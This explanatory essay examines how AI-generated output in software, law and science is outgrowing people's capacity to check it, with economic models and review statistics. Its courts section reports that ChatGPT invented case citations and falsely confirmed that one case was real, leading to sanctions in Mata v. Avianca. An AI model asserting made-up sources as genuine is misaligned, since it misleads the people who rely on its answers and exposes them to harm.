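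In one example, an AI system advises programmers against a common way of managing database connections in busy web services. The stored claim cites 12 incident reports and load tests, and records that an engineer, Alice, validated it with high confidence for web services. Six weeks later, her colleague Bob finds a case where the advice doesn't apply. He adds the exception to the claim's stated limits, and later users see both Alice's validation and Bob's correction.

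An object for the manager might include the finding that nurse visits reduced admissions from 150 to 120 among groups of 600 patients, the page of the trial report, the name of the statistician who checked it and a note that all the patients lived in cities. A colleague in a rural district would then know that the figure is genuine and that it may not apply to her patients.

Liu and colleagues argue that sharing checks changes what they cost, because one engineer can validate a claim and 99 others can use the result. A €30 check then costs 30 cents for each of the 100 users. But an error that the first person misses can also reach all 100. If it costs each of them €500, the possible loss is €50,000, so the break-even rule justifies a much more careful check than it would for a single user.

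The proposal is vulnerable to careless approval for the same reason. Liu and colleagues suggest different levels of scrutiny to keep the work manageable, and say that validation can be as light as confirming a suggestion. If someone confirms a suggestion in two seconds, other people may still rely on the resulting record for years. Reviewers should therefore record what they did, such as "compared both admission figures with page 7", so that later users can tell a careful check from a quick one.

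Nobody yet knows whether stored validation reduces mistakes in practice. Liu and colleagues hope for pilots in single fields within one to two years to measure whether validated objects lead to fewer later errors than unvalidated material. Those pilots should also count how often people reuse a claim outside its stated limits. For example, the colleague in the rural district may see the statistician's name and copy the figure without reading the note about cities.

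## What happens when output grows faster than checking?

Checking one research summary by the manager's procedure takes six hours. If AI systems let her colleagues produce 20 such summaries a week, the checking would take 120 hours, which is more than three people's working time. The region would have to hire more checkers, let the summaries wait, check them less thoroughly or use some unchecked.

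### An economic model of the gap

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a February 2026 paper by Catalini, Hui and Wu, argues that many organisations will use AI outputs unchecked. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) In the simplest version of the model, each task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty / automation capacity

cost to verify = wage × delay / experience

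Automation capacity combines computing power with recorded knowledge, and both can grow quickly. The delay is the time until someone can tell whether an output was right, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and two years for the manager's savings forecast. Experience is what the checker has learned from earlier work, and it grows slowly.

An organisation automates a task when a machine costs less than the wage. It can afford to verify the result when doing so costs less than a set budget. These two conditions divide work into four zones, shown here with examples from a health service.

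| Zone | Cheap to automate | Affordable to verify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Adding up clinic visits |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Forecasting savings two years ahead |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Changing a dressing |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Earning a patient's trust over several years |

A task can change zones without becoming harder. Suppose the wage is 60, the verification budget is 40 and a task has a difficulty of 100. With an automation capacity of 1, a machine would cost 100, so a person does the work. If capacity doubles, the machine costs 50 and is used instead. With a delay of 2 and experience of 4, verifying the result costs 30, which is within the budget. If experience later falls to 2, verifying costs 60, which exceeds the budget, and the task moves into the runaway risk zone.

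Organisations may keep automating such tasks because other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a home-care company sells AI forecasts, 5% of which are wrong. A check costs €80 and finds 80% of the errors. Each error costs the company €200 and its customers €5,000. On average, a check saves the company and its customers a combined €208, but only €8 of that goes to the company. Since this is less than the €80 cost, the company doesn't check under the break-even rule.

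When output grows faster than checking, the number of harmful outputs that get through can grow faster than output itself. If people can check 600 of 1,000 outputs and a tenth of the rest are harmful, 40 harmful outputs get through. If output rises tenfold to 10,000 and people can still check only 600, then 940 harmful outputs get through, more than twenty times as many.

### Fewer juniors, fewer future checkers

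Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation reduces the supply of people who can check. Junior staff learn to recognise errors by doing routine work, which organisations often automate first. They call this the Missing Junior Loop.

In the model, people gain experience through practice and lose a fixed share of it each year. Their stock of experience eventually settles at the share of time they spend practising divided by the rate of loss. If people spend half their time on work that builds experience and lose 10% of their experience a year, the stock settles at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If AI reduces that practice to a fifth of their time, the stock eventually falls to 2, and verifying costs two and a half times as much. After ten years the stock would still be about 3.1, so an employer might not notice the shortage until it was hard to reverse. Simulated practice could make up the lost time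 if it taught people as much as real work does.

Experienced staff may speed up the process when they correct an AI system's mistakes, because their corrections can become training data that lets the system take over more of their work.

The paper is theoretical, and its evidence for this part is indirect. It cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. An August 2026 update found a 19% gap in the most exposed jobs. These figures measure employment, not the ability to check, and the colonoscopy studies gave mixed results on whether that ability fades.

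Some of the conclusions also follow from the model's assumptions and definitions. In the model, people do less routine work as AI does more, and the simple version holds wages and verification budgets fixed. A check counts as execution once a program can perform it, as with an automatic software test, so verification includes only the checks that need people. In practice, better tests might let an organisation check far more with the same staff.

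In the model, tools that make an AI system's actions easier to inspect can reduce the effort needed for verification, and simulated practice can replace some lost experience. Developers can also design systems to act cautiously when nobody can supervise them. The model therefore describes a risk, and only data from particular fields can show how far it has materialised.

### When checking limits discovery

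The May 2026 paper *NOVA* reaches a related result for AI systems that search for new knowledge. Avestimehr and colleagues assume that the system generates candidates, such as possible proofs or molecules, and that somebody or something verifies each one. A fixed budget then covers

number of candidates = budget / (cost of generating one + cost of checking one)

When checking a candidate costs much more than generating it, checking limits the pace of discovery. Suppose a laboratory has €1,000, generating a candidate costs one cent, and checking it costs €30. The laboratory can afford to generate and check 33 candidates. If generation became free, it could still afford only 33, but if checking cost half as much, it could afford 66.

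If one candidate in ten is both new and right, and the check accepts 95% of those, the laboratory can expect about three discoveries from its 33 candidates. A better AI system could still help by producing better candidates. If three in ten were new and right, the same 33 checks would give about nine discoveries.

Avestimehr and colleagues note that their formula no longer applies if the system generates many candidates and sends only the most promising for checking. The best division of the budget then depends on how well the system ranks its own candidates. This matters for mathematics and drug research, where checking the best 30 of a thousand candidates may be much more productive than checking 30 at random.

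The number of candidates also has to grow faster than the number of discoveries, because the system keeps rediscovering what it has already found. Under one assumption about how quickly new discoveries become rarer, making ten times as many discoveries takes about 100 times as many candidates. If someone has to check every candidate, the amount of checking also grows about a hundredfold.

### Software: more code, thinner review

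The best evidence comes from software development, because companies record who wrote each change and who reviewed it. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can examine before merging it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

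AI may not have caused all of that increase. The study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months, and its main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come just from splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

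The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts these shares into numbers of pull requests, assuming that the shares and the volumes cover the same periods.

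| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed automatically | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Much of the additional human review was approval without a comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The record doesn't show whether a silent approval followed a careful reading.

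He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the 14 days after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. These measures can miss security holes, failures that appear months later and code that is hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes.

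### Is review getting thinner elsewhere?

That company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so it may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations and developers working on AI. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traceable use of AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of those without it, a similar share to early 2024. The review rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower.

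Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, this rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI pull requests and 46% for those without traceable AI use. Longer changes could explain part of the decline, because a reviewer may write two comments on a change whether it has 50 lines or 200. But the decline in the second group suggests that AI can reduce the attention available for everyone's work, or that much AI use leaves no trace.

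*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Among these, contributors with little ownership of the code received approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. The pattern was reversed for pull requests written without AI. The paper suggests that people may be using AI mainly for easy tasks, which could make light review reasonable.

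Other evidence points the other way. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared human pull requests with those from five AI coding agents. Pull requests from four of the agents received more comments on average than human ones, although projects merged pull requests from all five agents faster than human ones. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests also received about 9% more human comments than the same author's other pull requests, after adjusting for size.

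These findings are compatible. A reviewer may write more comments on each AI change because it is longer, but fewer per line, while other changes receive no human review. A count of comments can also mislead if it includes those from review software, which wrote about half of the comments at that company.

### From code to finished software

More code does not lead to an equal increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of their AI use. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes to a program, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

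The 180% increase in commits came with 50% more projects and 30% more releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for conversational assistants, with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks in the rest of the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for missing human work. A standard economic formula shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose AI and human effort have equal weight in producing software and AI effort rises by 180% while human effort stays the same:

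output = (0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5 × 1⁻³)^(−1/3) = 1.24

Output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited AI effort could raise it by at most 26%. If AI could fully replace human effort, the same increase in AI effort would raise output by 90%. The equal weights are an assumption chosen to show the mechanism.

Checking may not be the only human bottleneck. People also decide what to build and when to publish, and they have to agree on designs. The researchers found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage, and faster checking would not by itself give people more time to use apps. An MIT Sloan article on the study reports the conclusion that AI's effect on productivity depends on whether it eases these later constraints.

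### Courts: a duty to check before filing

Lawyers had a duty to check their citations before language models existed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure that their filings are accurate.

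Courts in several countries have since dealt with hundreds of filings containing invented material, and some have imposed larger penalties or referred lawyers to their regulators. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that lawyers who submit invented citations could face contempt proceedings. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, lawyers should verify the output of these tools, and how much checking they need to do depends on the tool and the task.

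The incentive to check should be strong, because looking up a citation is cheap. If it takes five minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, each check costs $25. Suppose the check always detects an invented case, and citing one would certainly lead to a $5,000 fine. Checking is then worthwhile when more than one citation in 200 is invented. If the lawyer expects to be caught only a tenth of the time, the threshold rises to one in 20. A lawyer who wrongly believes that the tool never invents cases sees no reason to check, whatever the chance of being caught.

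The number of known cases of invented citations can rise because more lawyers use AI, because more of them are careless, or because judges and opposing lawyers have become better at finding such citations, so it does not show whether lawyers now check more or less often. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to check the citations in random samples of filings from different years, including filings that nobody challenged.

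Courts have one advantage over many other fields, which is that the opposing side has a reason to look for errors and usually the training to recognise them. This protection is weaker when the opponent has no lawyer, or when a cited source exists but does not support the argument.

### Research: when writing a paper becomes cheap

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that scientific publishing relied on papers taking a lot of effort to write. That effort limited how many worthless papers reached reviewers, though it did not guarantee quality. AI has reduced the effort of writing a plausible paper much more than the effort of checking one.

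A field can review all its papers properly only while the total work stays within its reviewers' capacity. If reviewers have 10,000 hours a month and a proper review takes five hours, they can review 2,000 papers a month. If researchers submit 4,000, the reviewers must spend half as long on each one or leave half of them unreviewed.

The rise in fabricated references suggests that more errors now get past reviewers. Topaz and colleagues found that the share of biomedical papers with at least one rose roughly tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. Such papers are still rare, and their results may be sound. But a reference is one of the easiest things in a paper to check, so reviewers who miss a fabricated one may also miss errors that are harder to find.

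Some institutions have responded by restricting what they accept. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, began requiring survey articles to pass peer review first. According to Ma, the explanation was that generative AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. The rule protects the archive's moderators but moves the work of checking to journals and conferences.

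Reviewers there also use AI. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. That figure depends on AI-detection software, which can make mistakes, and a reviewer may read a paper carefully before asking AI to write up the comments. But if the paper and its review come from AI systems that make the same mistake, the review may add little evidence that the paper is right.

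Ma doubts that better AI systems could solve the problem, for two reasons. People who want to publish worthless papers can keep using cheap, unreliable systems even when better ones exist. And while a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, somebody still has to run even a better checker on each one. Ma also cites benchmarks in which automated systems missed many significant errors in manuscripts.

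The argument about bad actors is convincing as long as institutions reward people for the number of papers they publish. The argument about scale is weaker because programs can check many papers at once when the question is narrow enough, as in Zhao and colleagues' audit of references. But checking whether an experiment supports its conclusion is much harder to automate.

Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper. It links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, as does the project map that Celik and Al-Hashimi propose, so a reader can check one part without reconstructing the whole argument. For a trial of home visits, the claim that visits reduced admissions by a fifth might link to the admission figures and to the assumption that the two groups of patients were equally ill. If the blueprint took an author ten hours and saved each of 20 readers one hour, it would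 save ten hours overall.

A prototype exists, but Ma does not claim that blueprints are a complete solution. An AI system could produce a plausible blueprint for a weak paper, and reviewers would still need expertise to decide whether the evidence supports a claim. The blueprint would at least show them which evidence to look at.

### Who answers for unchecked output?

The three fields hold different people responsible.

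| Field | Who usually answers for an error | Who can find it before it does harm | What is known about checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The company or the project's maintainers | Colleagues, tests and review software | At one company, the share of changes with human review fell from 89% to 68% |
| Courts | The lawyer who signs the filing | Opposing lawyers and judges | Courts have punished many lawyers, but the rate of checking is unknown |
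| Research | The named authors | Reviewers and editors | Invented references have become more common, and some reviewers use AI to write reviews |

Lawyers face the clearest personal penalties, yet some still file invented citations. Medical journals that follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also hold authors responsible for AI-generated material and do not accept AI systems as authors, but invented references have become more common in biomedical papers. The problem might have been worse without these rules, so the increase does not show that holding people responsible has no effect.

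A penalty can make people check more only if they know that the output may be wrong and expect someone to find the error. In court, an opponent often looks up the cited cases within weeks. Readers of a scientific paper may never look up its references, or may do so only after the author has moved to another job. Responsibility is weaker still when nobody can discover the truth, as with a forecast of savings from a scheme that a region introduces everywhere, leaving no area without it for comparison.

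Naming someone as responsible for output also does not give them time to check it. At the software company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. If an employer doubles the work and keeps the same people responsible, those people may approve more of it without reading it. The AI Act's labelling exemption for publishers requires human review as well as editorial responsibility, but it does not say how long the review should take.

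An employer could make responsibility more effective by limiting output to what its staff can check. The health service might allow the manager's department to publish six summaries a week if it has 36 hours for checking. To publish more, the department would have to add checking time or show that a shorter procedure finds enough of the errors. Catalini and colleagues propose a similar limit on the amount of AI work, which they would lower as the share of unverified work rises.

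### Does the work of checking cancel the gains?

In a 2025 trial cited by He et al., experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. The trial, run by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, seems to support some people's conclusion that AI saves no time once someone has checked its output properly. However, it measured total working time, including writing instructions and waiting for answers, so it does not show that checking alone caused the delay.

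The result is also outdated as a guide to current tools. In February 2026 METR reported that developers who returned for a later experiment appeared to work faster with AI. The estimate was uncertain, partly because some developers left out tasks they did not want to do without AI.

The later field studies are evidence against the claim that checking cancels all the gains. Demirer and colleagues found 30% more releases, and developers at the company that He and colleagues studied also produced more. The gains vary with the work, however. Adopting AI raised output there by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. METR's trial also involved mature projects, so the studies may disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

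Some of the gain at the company may have come from reviewing less. For 89% of the 310 pull requests in the table to get a human review, people would have had to review 276 instead of 211, or 31% more. He et al. deliberately count the move to automated review as part of AI's total effect, so their estimate does not show how much of the gain would remain under the old review standard. AI also cost more as developers used it more heavily. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one coding tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

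The break-even rule may favour skipping human review for many small changes if automated review and tests catch most errors and developers can quickly reverse a bad change. But skipping human review would be a poor choice for a change to the system that stores patients' medication doses.

The time the manager saves depends on the same choice. Suppose she would need 24 hours to read the 40 articles and write the summary herself. With an AI draft and six hours of checking, she saves 18 hours. If she reads all 40 articles to check the draft, she saves only four. If she also has to rewrite a fifth of the draft, she may save almost nothing, though she will know the evidence much better.
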